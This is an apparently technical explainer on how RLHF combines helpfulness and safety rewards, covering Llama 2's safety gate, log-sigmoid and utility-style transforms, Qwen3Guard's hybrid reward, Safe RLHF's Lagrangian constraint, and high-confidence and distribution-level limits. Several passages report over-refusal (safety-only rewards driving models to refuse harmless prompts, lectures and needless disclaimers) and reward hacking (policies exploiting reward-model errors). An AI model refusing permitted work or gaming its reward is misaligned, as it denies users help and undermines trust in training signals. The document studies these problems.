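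The logarithm in the second line is the logit function, which reverses the sigmoid that mapped the scores to between 0 and 1. A score of 0.91 becomes 2.31, and 0.05 becomes −2.94. Whitening then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which Meta found important for stability and for balance with the KL penalty. The last step subtracts that penalty, weighted by $\beta = 0.01$ for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

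On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe according to annotators (a precision of 0.89). Only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low (a recall of 0.55). For every 1,000 unsafe answers, the threshold would catch 550, along with about 68 safe ones. At a threshold of 0.5, Meta's safety model caught 90.4% of unsafe answers, so the lower threshold misses many more of them in exchange for fewer false alarms.

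Both figures come from prompts that annotators wrote to provoke harm, but the threshold affects only untagged prompts, so the figures don't show how well it works there. Unsafe answers should be much rarer on untagged prompts, which lowers precision. About 44% of the answers in Meta's safety data were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, about 5% of its safe answers scored below 0.15. If the error rates were the same on untagged prompts but only 1% of answers were unsafe, about nine in ten of the answers scoring below 0.15 would be safe. The real proportion is probably lower, because a safe answer about cooking should be easier to recognise than a safe answer to a hostile prompt.

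The reward also jumps at the threshold. Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.66. Raising its safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 would raise its reward from 0.14 to 0.66, a difference of about 2.5 after the logit. PPO can handle this jump because it does not use the slope of the reward function, but a tiny error in a safety score near 0.15 becomes a large error in the reward.

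The gate can give a safe but very unhelpful answer a lower reward than an unsafe one. One version of Llama 2 responded to a playful prompt about pizza with a lecture on respectful language, which scored 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness. If the prompt was untagged, the gate would give this answer a reward of 0.04. An unsafe answer to the same prompt with a safety score of 0.14 would get a reward of 0.14. Reinforcement learning would then favour the unsafe answer over the useless one, although both rewards are low and a normal answer would score much higher.

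The newsletter Interconnects criticised how the method handles strong disagreement between the two reward models, where an answer is very helpful but unsafe or the reverse. The gate settles these cases crudely. If the prompt is tagged, only the safety score counts, and if it isn't, an answer that the safety model rates as probably unsafe can still get full credit for helpfulness.

### One prompt under each rule

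An example from Llama 2 shows how much the rule matters. Meta trained versions of the chat model with different shares of the safety data and gave each the same prompt, which asked for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. Touvron and colleagues list the safety and helpfulness scores for five of the answers. The rewards below are calculated from those published scores, since Meta didn't use the gate to choose between these answers. The highest reward under each rule is in bold.

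| Safety data used | Answer | $s$ | $h$ | Gate, untagged | Gate, tagged | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Insulting jokes, with a request not to hurt anyone | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 10% | Insulting jokes, with a reminder that they are in fun | 0.18 | 0.66 | **0.66** | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 25% | A refusal, followed by mild jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.91 | **1.39** | **0.44** | **0.48** |
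| 50% | A refusal with general advice | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.41 | **0.94** | 1.35 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 100% | A refusal with general advice | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 1.31 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

With the gate, which response gets the highest reward depends on whether the prompt is tagged. If it is untagged, the insulting jokes get the highest reward because their safety score of 0.18 is just above the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would have given the highest reward to the mild jokes instead. If the prompt is tagged, a refusal gets the highest reward, although its safety score is only 0.03 higher than that of the mild jokes. The mild jokes are more helpful, but the gate does not count helpfulness when the prompt is tagged.

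The equal-weight sum, the product and the minimum all give the highest reward to the mild jokes. The sum does so for any safety weight between about 0.20 and 0.70. The insulting jokes get the highest reward below that range, and the refusal from the version trained with 50% of the safety data gets it above that range.

The result also depends on the scale of the scores. The sums in the table use scores between 0 and 1. If a developer adds the logits instead, the 50% refusal gets the higher reward, 2.39 compared with 2.23 for the mild jokes. The logit stretches the scale near 1, which makes the small difference in safety between 0.91 and 0.94 larger than the difference in helpfulness. Describing a rule as "an equal-weight sum" is therefore incomplete without the scale.

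On a harmless prompt, the sum can favour refusing when the other rules don't. Meta also asked the models what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The version trained without safety data wrongly described it as a spicy Thai dish and scored 0.53 for safety and 0.18 for helpfulness. The version trained with half the safety data refused to discuss it and scored 0.89 for safety and 0.09 for helpfulness. The sum favours the refusal, 0.98 to 0.71, because the safety scores differ by much more than the helpfulness scores. The product and the minimum favour the wrong answer, as does the gate if the prompt is untagged.

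### Sums that work like a logical "and"

A developer who wants answers to be both safe and helpful can start from that goal and derive the rule. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, did this by treating training as conditioning. They wanted a policy that writes answers as the reference model would, given that the answer is good. By Bayes' rule, its probabilities are proportional to

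$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, P(\text{good}\,|\,x,y)$$

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy for a reward $u$ has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the two expressions match if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good. Other values of $\beta$ only change how strongly the policy prefers good answers.

It remains to define "good". The zero point of Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary and can differ between prompts, so a score of 2 could be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. Wang and colleagues solve this by calling an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer for the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that as $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer's score, so the reward becomes

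$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

This reward has the same form as the negative of the basic reward-model loss, with the reference in place of the rejected answer. An extra point of score adds nearly a full point of reward when the score is far below the reference, but almost nothing when it is far above.

Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. A reader would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and a learned reward model probably can't detect it reliably either. With $\beta = 1$, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds in favour of the second answer by about 10. Training on the log-sigmoid reward multiplies them by $0.999/0.99 \approx 1.01$.

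For several qualities, Wang and colleagues assume that the judgements are independent once the prompt and answer are fixed. The probability that an answer is good in every respect is then the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma(r_i - r_{i,\text{ref}})$$

Suppose one answer beats the safety and helpfulness references 90% of the time each, while another beats one reference 45% of the time and the other 99%. The raw scores, measured from the references, add up to 4.39 for both answers, so a plain sum rates them equally. The probability of being good in both respects is 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 for the lopsided one, so the transformed reward favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8.

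If both references are at zero, which is 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, this rule's sum of log-sigmoids is the logarithm of the product of the 0-to-1 scores, so the mild jokes would win in the comedy-roast example. Moving a reference changes the balance much as changing a weight does. If the safety reference rises to 0.9 on the 0-to-1 scale and the helpfulness reference stays at 0.5, the product is 0.254 for the mild jokes and 0.260 for the 50% refusal, so the refusal wins. Lowering a reference has the opposite effect, because answers easily exceed it and training can concentrate on the other score.

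Wang and colleagues tested the method with Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, reward models of 220 million parameters each, and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. They compared it with weighted sums of the raw scores, trying nine weights and reporting the best. For PPO, they estimated the references from the scores of 64 answers that the starting model wrote to each prompt. They set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile, higher than the median they had used in best-of-$k$ sampling.

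An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum produced wins more often than the best raw sum at every level of KL divergence compared. It also did better when the method was to sample up to 191 answers and keep the one with the highest reward, and in PPO runs that stayed close to the starting model. Those cases leave little room to exploit the reward model's errors, so the gain there probably comes from the transformed sum's preference for balanced answers. When PPO moved the policy further from the starting model, the raw sum's results got worse and the difference grew.

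The transformation also improved results with single rewards, which supports the second part of the explanation, that it limits reward hacking. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores increasingly formatted their answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores kept telling users to consult a professional. Both patterns were much less common with the transformed reward. Centring the scores without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, and the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero did worse than raw scores, so the transformation needs a reference for each prompt.

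The comparison was fair to the weighted sum, because Wang and colleagues tuned its weight on the evaluation measure and did less to tune the references. But the measure counts only answers that do well on both qualities, which is what the transformed reward is designed to encourage. A developer willing to accept slightly less safety for a lot more helpfulness would want a different test. The larger reward model also learned from the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it could share some of their errors.

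The independence assumption is doubtful for some prompts. A rater who thinks a chemistry question is innocent may find a full answer both helpful and harmless, while one who suspects the motive may find it neither. If half the raters hold each view, half find the answer both helpful and harmless, whereas the formula implies that only a quarter do.

Margins in the reward-model loss would also interfere with the method, which relies on score gaps being log-odds. A margin widens the gaps, so the transformed reward can barely increase with the score for an answer that one person in ten still finds worse than the reference.

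### A steeper penalty below a threshold

The method of Maura-Rivero and colleagues also makes low scores matter more than high ones, but their formula comes from economics. The Inada conditions describe a utility function in which more of a good is always better, each extra unit adds less, the benefit of another unit eventually vanishes, and the first unit is enormously valuable. For an acceptable level $\tau$ of a score $r$, their transformation is

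$$T(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r > \tau \\[2mm] b\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly extra points lose value above the threshold and $b$ sets the penalty below it. When $\gamma = 1$, the upper line becomes $\ln(r-\tau+1)$. With $\gamma = 0$ and $b = 1$, the score keeps its usual slope everywhere.

They chose $\tau = 0$, $\gamma = 1$ and $b = 2$ after a small search. They transformed only the harmlessness score and added the helpfulness score unchanged. An answer with a harmlessness score of −2 and a helpfulness score of 4 gets $-4 + 4 = 0$, while an answer that scores 1 on both gets $\ln 2 + 1 = 1.69$. A plain sum would give both answers 2.

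The slope of each transformation shows how much a small improvement in the score is worth:

| Distance from the threshold or reference | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Utility-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0.95 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.73 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The penalty below the threshold is steeper than with the log-sigmoid but still linear. Even a very unsafe answer can therefore get a positive reward if its helpfulness score is high enough. The slope also stays finite, although the last Inada condition requires it to become infinite. The Inada conditions inspired the formula but don't justify its particular numbers.

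Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's data and had a larger Gemma model compare its answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. They also removed one part of the transformation at a time. In the table, ties count as half a win in the preference rate and are excluded from the win rate.

| Transformation | Harmlessness: preference rate | Win rate | Ties | Helpfulness: preference rate | Win rate | Ties |
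|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ($\gamma=1$, $b=2$) | 0.61 | 75% | 55% | 0.52 | 52% | 19% |
| No extra penalty ($\gamma=1$, $b=1$) | 0.57 | 88% | 82% | 0.27 | 7% | 45% |
| No flattening ($\gamma=0$, $b=2$) | 0.57 | 65% | 52% | 0.59 | 60% | 16% |

The 75% win rate on harmlessness excludes ties, which made up more than half of the comparisons. The judge rated the new model more harmless in about 34% of all comparisons and less harmless in about 11%. Helpfulness was almost unchanged.

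Removing the flattening made the model more helpful and slightly less harmless, and its average preference rate over the two tests was a little higher than the full version's. A plain sum with a double penalty for low harmlessness scores might therefore do about as well as the full formula.

The result without the extra penalty is hard to explain. Above the threshold, this version gives harmlessness less weight than the plain sum does, and below it the two rules are identical. That should have made the model less cautious, but the model became so evasive that it won only 7% of the helpfulness comparisons that weren't ties. Something else in training probably caused this. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that the results are sensitive to the settings, which makes the smaller differences in the table less reliable.

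The plain-sum model was also a weak baseline. When a user asked for hot dog toppings, it suggested none and said it was not a doctor. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used only equal weights for this baseline, so a different weight might have removed some of these disclaimers without transforming the scores.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also disagree with Wang and colleagues about the threshold, presenting one fixed value, chosen by experiment, as more principled and scalable than a reference for each prompt. Wang and colleagues object that a fixed value has no consistent meaning, since the zero point of Bradley-Terry scores can differ between prompts. Wang and colleagues' test with a fixed zero supports the objection, but it concerned helpfulness, while Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only harmlessness scores. A fixed threshold might work better for harmlessness if most safe answers get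 similar scores, though neither experiment tested this.

### Penalising refusals

None of these formulas treats refusals as a separate case. A refusal earns a high safety score and usually a low helpfulness score, and the formula determines how much reward that combination receives. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which Alibaba's Qwen team accounted for refusals explicitly. Qwen3Guard is a classifier that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe and also detects refusals. The team used the classifier's 4-billion-parameter version to provide rewards for training Qwen3-4B, a chat model that can reason at length before answering.

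They first tried a reward based on safety alone. For a prompt $x$, reasoning $t$ and final answer $y$, it is

$$r(x,t,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if both } t \text{ and } y \text{ are safe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A controversial label counts as not safe. The alternative, a hybrid reward, adds a helpfulness score $h$ from a separate reward model, WorldPM-HelpSteer2, whose scores are not confined to the range from 0 to 1:

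$$r(x,t,y) = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if } t \text{ or } y \text{ is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if } y \text{ is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the helpfulness score is 3, the reward is 3 for a safe answer that isn't a refusal, −5 for a refusal and −10 for an unsafe answer. This is a gate like Llama 2's, but it only caps the helpfulness score and never replaces it with a safety score. A safe answer can earn less than an unsafe one only if its helpfulness score is below −10, but it can earn less than a refusal if its score is below −5.

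The Qwen team trained only on harmful prompts, some direct and some disguised. They generated eight answers to each prompt and dropped the prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, since these gave no useful contrast. On harmful prompts, the hybrid reward still scores a refusal well above an unsafe answer, but it also rewards the model for finding a safe reply that is more useful than a refusal, such as an explanation of the risks.

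The team measured safety with a large Qwen3 model and with WildGuard, an independent safety classifier, to avoid grading the trained model with the classifier used in its training. The test set had 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Mode | Reward | Safe (Qwen3 judge) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard (chat) | AIME25 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | GPQA (science) |
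|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| No reasoning | Safety only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| No reasoning | Hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Reasoning | Before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Reasoning | Safety only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
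| Reasoning | Hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

With the safety-only reward, the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything, since the reward did not penalize refusing harmless prompts. If the 96.6% refusal rate covers all 2,210 test prompts, the model must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones.

The hybrid reward kept refusals below their original level in both modes and still made the model much safer, although the size of the improvement depends on the judge. In non-reasoning mode, WildGuard rated 1.9% of the hybrid model's answers unsafe, while the Qwen3 judge rated 13.5% unsafe. The two judges agreed almost completely about the safety-only model, probably because a refusal is easy to recognise as safe. The hybrid reward encourages partial answers to harmful requests, which are harder to classify. Developers should therefore not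 rely on the WildGuard figure alone, although the Qwen team emphasises it.

The effects on other abilities are mixed. The hybrid model did better on Arena-Hard in both modes, which fits the use of a helpfulness reward. With reasoning, its GPQA score fell by 4.7 points and its AIME25 score by 2.1. The safety-only model's score also fell on GPQA, by 2.8 points, so part of the hybrid model's GPQA decline may come from safety training in general.

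The hybrid reward introduces both a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusals, and the Qwen team didn't test them separately. If WorldPM already gives refusals low scores, the helpfulness score alone might have prevented most of them. A test without the cap of −5 would show whether refusals need a separate rule.

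## Treating safety as a constraint

With a weighted sum, the developer decides in advance how much helpfulness a given amount of harm is worth. Another approach is to decide how much harm is acceptable and let training find the weight. The policy then maximises expected helpfulness while expected harm stays under a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

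Here $r$ is the helpfulness reward, $c$ is the cost (a score for how harmful an answer is), and $\tau$ is the limit. Both expectations are averages over the training prompts and the policy's answers to them. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) took this formulation from safe reinforcement learning, which optimises policies under such limits, and applied it to language models.

### Separate labels and a cost model

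Dai and colleagues had annotators first mark each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or self-harm. The annotators then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Each pair therefore has both labels, whereas Meta used different prompts for the helpfulness and safety comparisons it collected for Llama 2.

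Annotators agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons. When Dai and colleagues asked for a single overall preference instead, agreement was 61.7%. Separate questions seem to make the task somewhat easier, though the labels remain noisy.

The helpfulness reward model uses the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons, with higher scores for more harmful answers, and also from the safe/unsafe labels. If $y_h$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one, its loss is

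$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma\big(c(y_h)-c(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_h\,c(y_h)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\,c(y_l)\big)$$

where $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it. They amount to extra Bradley-Terry comparisons with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero.

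Suppose both answers are unsafe and have costs of 2 and 0.5. The comparison term is 0.20 and the two label terms are 0.13 and 0.47, for a total loss of 0.80. Subtracting 1 from both costs leaves the comparison term unchanged but raises the total to 1.49, because the milder answer now has a cost of −0.5, which counts as safe. The labels therefore fix the zero point, which comparisons alone leave arbitrary. A limit on the average cost is meaningful only if the zero point is fixed.

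The first cost model put 95.6% of test answers on the correct side of zero. The later models scored about 85%, perhaps because later data included more adversarial prompts. All of them ordered about 75% of answer pairs correctly. When Dai and colleagues used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less, so the comparisons between answers evidently added useful information.

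### How the multiplier changes

Dai and colleagues started from a stricter goal, that every answer should have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so they limited the average cost instead. They handle the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which acts as a price for harm:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-\tau\big)$$

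Training alternates between two updates. PPO improves the policy using the current $\lambda$, and then $\lambda$ changes according to

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar c_k - \tau)$$

where $\bar c_k$ is a moving average of the cost of the policy's answers and $\alpha$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

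In the last of their three training rounds, Dai and colleagues used $\tau=-3$, $\alpha=0.04$ and a starting multiplier of 1. With those settings and made-up average costs, three updates look like this:

| Average cost | Excess over the limit | Change in $\ln\lambda$ | New $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | +0.200 | 1.22 |
| −1 | 2 | +0.098 | 1.35 |
| −4 | −1 | −0.054 | 1.28 |

The multiplier $\lambda$ determines which answers score higher. Suppose a detailed answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, while a careful answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. At $\lambda=1$, $r-\lambda c$ is 2 for both. After the second update, $\lambda$ is 1.35, and the detailed answer scores 1.65 while the careful one scores 2.35.

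Updating the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive, but it also makes each relative change depend on $\lambda$. An excess of 5 raises a multiplier of 1 by 22% but a multiplier of 0.01 by only 0.2%. So if the policy has stayed well under the limit long enough to drive $\lambda$ close to zero, the penalty will be slow to return when harm increases.

Dai and colleagues also divide the combined policy loss by $1+\lambda$, so a rising multiplier changes the balance between reward and cost without making the updates larger. At $\lambda=1.35$, reward gets 43% of the weight and cost gets 57%. They put half of the KL penalty in the reward and half in the cost, which keeps the penalty's contribution constant after the division. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images and uses the same multiplier update and division.

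### Safe RLHF's results

The experiment started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model based on Meta's first LLaMA. In each of the three rounds, researchers collected new comparisons, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the policy. From the second round, they also attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers.

The share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts, as labelled by crowdworkers, fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The final model also gained on both goals in pairwise comparisons, which Dai and colleagues converted to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess:

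| Judge | Helpfulness gain | Harmlessness gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 245 | 268 |
| People | 364 | 238 |

On the usual Elo scale, the human figures correspond to people preferring the final model to Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. These gains also reflect three rounds of new data and adversarial prompts, so they don't show how much the constraint itself contributed.

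To compare Safe RLHF with fixed weights, Dai and colleagues trained policies on $r-\nu c$ with $\nu$ held at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 then compared the policies' answers with Alpaca-7B's. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but still produced smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

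### When a limit and a weight are equivalent

If $\lambda$ is fixed, the term $\lambda\tau$ is a constant and doesn't affect which policy is best, so the constrained problem has the same solution as a weighted sum. The best policy has the same form as in DPO's derivation, with $r-\lambda c$ in place of the reward, so its probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average cost under this policy never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so the right multiplier for a given limit can be found with a one-dimensional search.

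The detailed and careful answers above illustrate this. Suppose the reference model gives each of them half the time and $\beta=1$:

| $\lambda$ | Share of detailed answers | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 12% | −0.76 |

Setting a limit of 0 leads to the same policy as setting a fixed weight of 1. In general, for any limit, some fixed weight gives the same policy, provided that at least one policy can stay strictly below the limit and training finds the best policy.

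This makes Safe RLHF's lead over all seven fixed weights harder to interpret. The best fixed weight may lie between the values tested, which jump from 1 to 2 and then to 5. Or changing the weight during training may help a real network, which never reaches the theoretical optimum. Fixing the weight at the value where Safe RLHF's multiplier settled would help distinguish these explanations.

In practice, the multiplier adjusts the weight during training, so researchers don't have to fix it beforehand. A fixed weight that works in one round may be wrong in the next, because the prompts have changed and a new cost model may use a different scale. Dai and colleagues say that by the third round the model was already safe enough that training only maintained harmlessness, while helpfulness continued to improve. But they still chose the limit by hand, lowering it from 0 to −3 after the first round,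 and a limit of −3 on a learned scale isn't obviously easier to choose than a weight of 2.

The multiplier doesn't have to change during training, and it can be used without training the policy at all. Chittepu and colleagues sample answers from an unchanged language model for a small set of prompts and use them to search for the $\lambda$ that would meet the limit. They then pick the answer with the highest $r-\lambda c$ from several candidates. In their tests, this came close to methods that fine-tune the model. The chosen $\lambda$ can fail to meet the limit if users' prompts differ from those in the small set. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty.

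### What a limit on the average allows

In the two-answer example, half of the answers from the policy with $\lambda=1$ are on the unsafe side of zero, but the policy meets a limit of 0 because the careful answers offset them. Rare but severe harm can be offset in the same way. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49.

The average also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a policy's average cost is 4 on hostile prompts and −4 on ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is 0. If 80% of the prompts are ordinary, it falls to −2.4. The multiplier would then fall too, weakening the penalty on hostile prompts even though the policy handles them no better.

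*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a limit on average cost is inadequate where rare failures matter most, such as insecure code or leaks of private data. It proposes limiting the distribution of costs. An earlier method instead addresses the uncertainty in measuring the average.

### High-confidence limits

During training, the developer estimates the average cost from a sample of answers, and the true average may be higher. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with HC-RLHF, which sets aside some prompts for a final safety test. If $\bar c$ is the average cost of $m$ answers to those prompts and $s$ is their standard deviation, the policy passes if

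$$\bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le \tau$$

The second term, taken from Student's t-test, is an allowance for sampling error, and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of approving a policy whose true average is over the limit. If the policy fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can keep the old model. Training uses a stricter check, with a larger allowance, because repeated checks on the training data can make a policy look safer than it is.

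A policy that rarely causes severe harm can still pass the test. With 400 test answers, four with a cost of 50 and the rest with −1, the average is −0.49 and the upper bound for $\delta=0.1$ is −0.16, which meets a limit of 0. With only 100 answers in the same proportions, the bound is 0.17 and the algorithm rejects the policy. The larger sample passes because it measures the average more precisely, and this policy's average is below the limit.

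The guarantee also assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is least realistic when severe harms are rare. Suppose one answer in 500 has a cost of 100 and the others have a cost of −0.1. The true average is 0.1, just over the limit, but about 45% of samples of 400 answers would contain no severe case and would pass, far more than the 10% that the guarantee allows. Chittepu and colleagues show that Hoeffding's inequality could replace the t-test. The inequality doesn't require normality, but it needs a known range of possible costs and usually gives a more cautious bound. With either test, the guarantee applies only if users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

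They tested HC-RLHF on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials with the smallest model and $\delta=0.1$, every trained policy passed its safety test and was also within the limit on a large held-out set. This is consistent with the guarantee, although a method with a true failure rate of 10% would have no failures in 30 trials about 4% of the time. Because no policy failed the safety test, the trials didn't show how well the test rejects unsafe policies. In single runs with five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met all of them, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

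GPT-4 also compared how 3-billion-parameter Llama models trained with each method answered 100 new prompts. It preferred HC-RLHF's answer for helpfulness in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%.

However, Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model without the safe/unsafe labels. They used this cost model for both methods, so the Safe RLHF in their comparison lacks a part that Dai and colleagues considered crucial. Without the labels, nothing in the cost model's training ties a cost of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. The safety test can establish with high confidence that the average cost is below zero, but this is weaker evidence about harm than it would be with Dai and colleagues' cost model.

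### Limits on the whole cost distribution

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), the method in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compares the new policy's costs with those of a reference policy from the lowest to the highest. Ideally the new policy has a lower or equal cost at every quantile, including the worst 1% of answers. Statisticians call this relationship first-order stochastic dominance. With $Q(q)$ for the cost at quantile $q$, RAD requires

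$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

where $w(q)$ sets how much each quantile counts and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this requirement too.

The formula counts improvements and ignores deterioration, so satisfying the constraint doesn't prove dominance. Suppose the reference policy's four equally common answers have costs of −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the new policy's have costs of −10, −8, −6 and 12. With equal weights, the score is $(8+8+8+0)/4=6$, which satisfies the constraint for $\kappa=5$ even though the worst answer's cost has risen from 4 to 12. With all the weight on the worst quarter, the score is 0 and the policy fails. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the score alone doesn't prove dominance, but say that deterioration typically approaches zero as training converges.

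They trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of seven weightings and compared the results with Safe RLHF. Before this training, the cost model rated 55% of Qwen's answers as safe. After it, GPT-4o-mini judged which method's answers were less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Safe answers (cost model) | HarmBench: better than Safe RLHF | Tie | Worse |
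|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93 | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92 | 38.0 | 22.2 | 39.8 |
| RAD, 90th percentile only | 88 | 39.6 | 28.6 | 31.8 |
| RAD, worst tenth only | 97 | 28.6 | 46.5 | 24.9 |
| RAD, linear weights | 94 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 28.9 |
| RAD, power weights | 96 | 30.4 | 48.9 | 20.7 |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96 | 28.0 | 52.2 | 19.9 |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96 | 24.7 | 49.7 | 25.5 |

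Weighting all costs equally gave no improvement over Safe RLHF. Any benefit came from putting more weight on the highest costs, and on HarmBench only the power and exponential weights had a lead that looks clear given the variation between runs. Those two were about as helpful as Safe RLHF according to the reward model. The version that counted only the worst tenth of costs was less helpful. It had lower costs than Safe RLHF in that tenth but a higher average cost, as expected when the remaining costs are ignored.

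The training algorithm may explain some of these differences, since Safe RLHF used a value model and RAD used a simpler method without one. The HarmBench comparison measures how often one answer is less harmful than another, not how severe the worst answers are.

Even a well-chosen weighting depends on the cost model giving severe harms much higher costs than mild ones. Comparisons alone don't ensure this, because a small difference in harm that everyone notices can produce as wide a gap in cost as a large one.

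### Learning without reward and cost models

The methods above all train on the scores of learned models, and the policy can exploit those models' errors. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) removes both learned models. At every training step, people compare pairs of interactions for helpfulness and harmlessness, and judge whether single interactions are harmless enough. The algorithm converts the shares of votes into estimates of value. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for example, a 73% vote for one interaction implies a difference of 1 in value. The algorithm then uses these estimates to update the policy and the multiplier.

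One version of the algorithm collects comparisons for every combination of state and action, which in a chatbot would mean every conversation so far and every possible continuation. Liu and colleagues prove that its average shortfall in helpfulness, compared with the best policy that meets the limit, is at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T} + L\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}} + \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

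The same bound applies to how far average harmlessness falls short of the requirement. $T$ is the number of training steps, $M$ is the number of people who judge each item, and $H$ is the length of the interactions. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later events less weight, and $L$ measures how sensitive the value estimates are to errors in the vote shares. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the first term, but the second term shrinks only with more judges.

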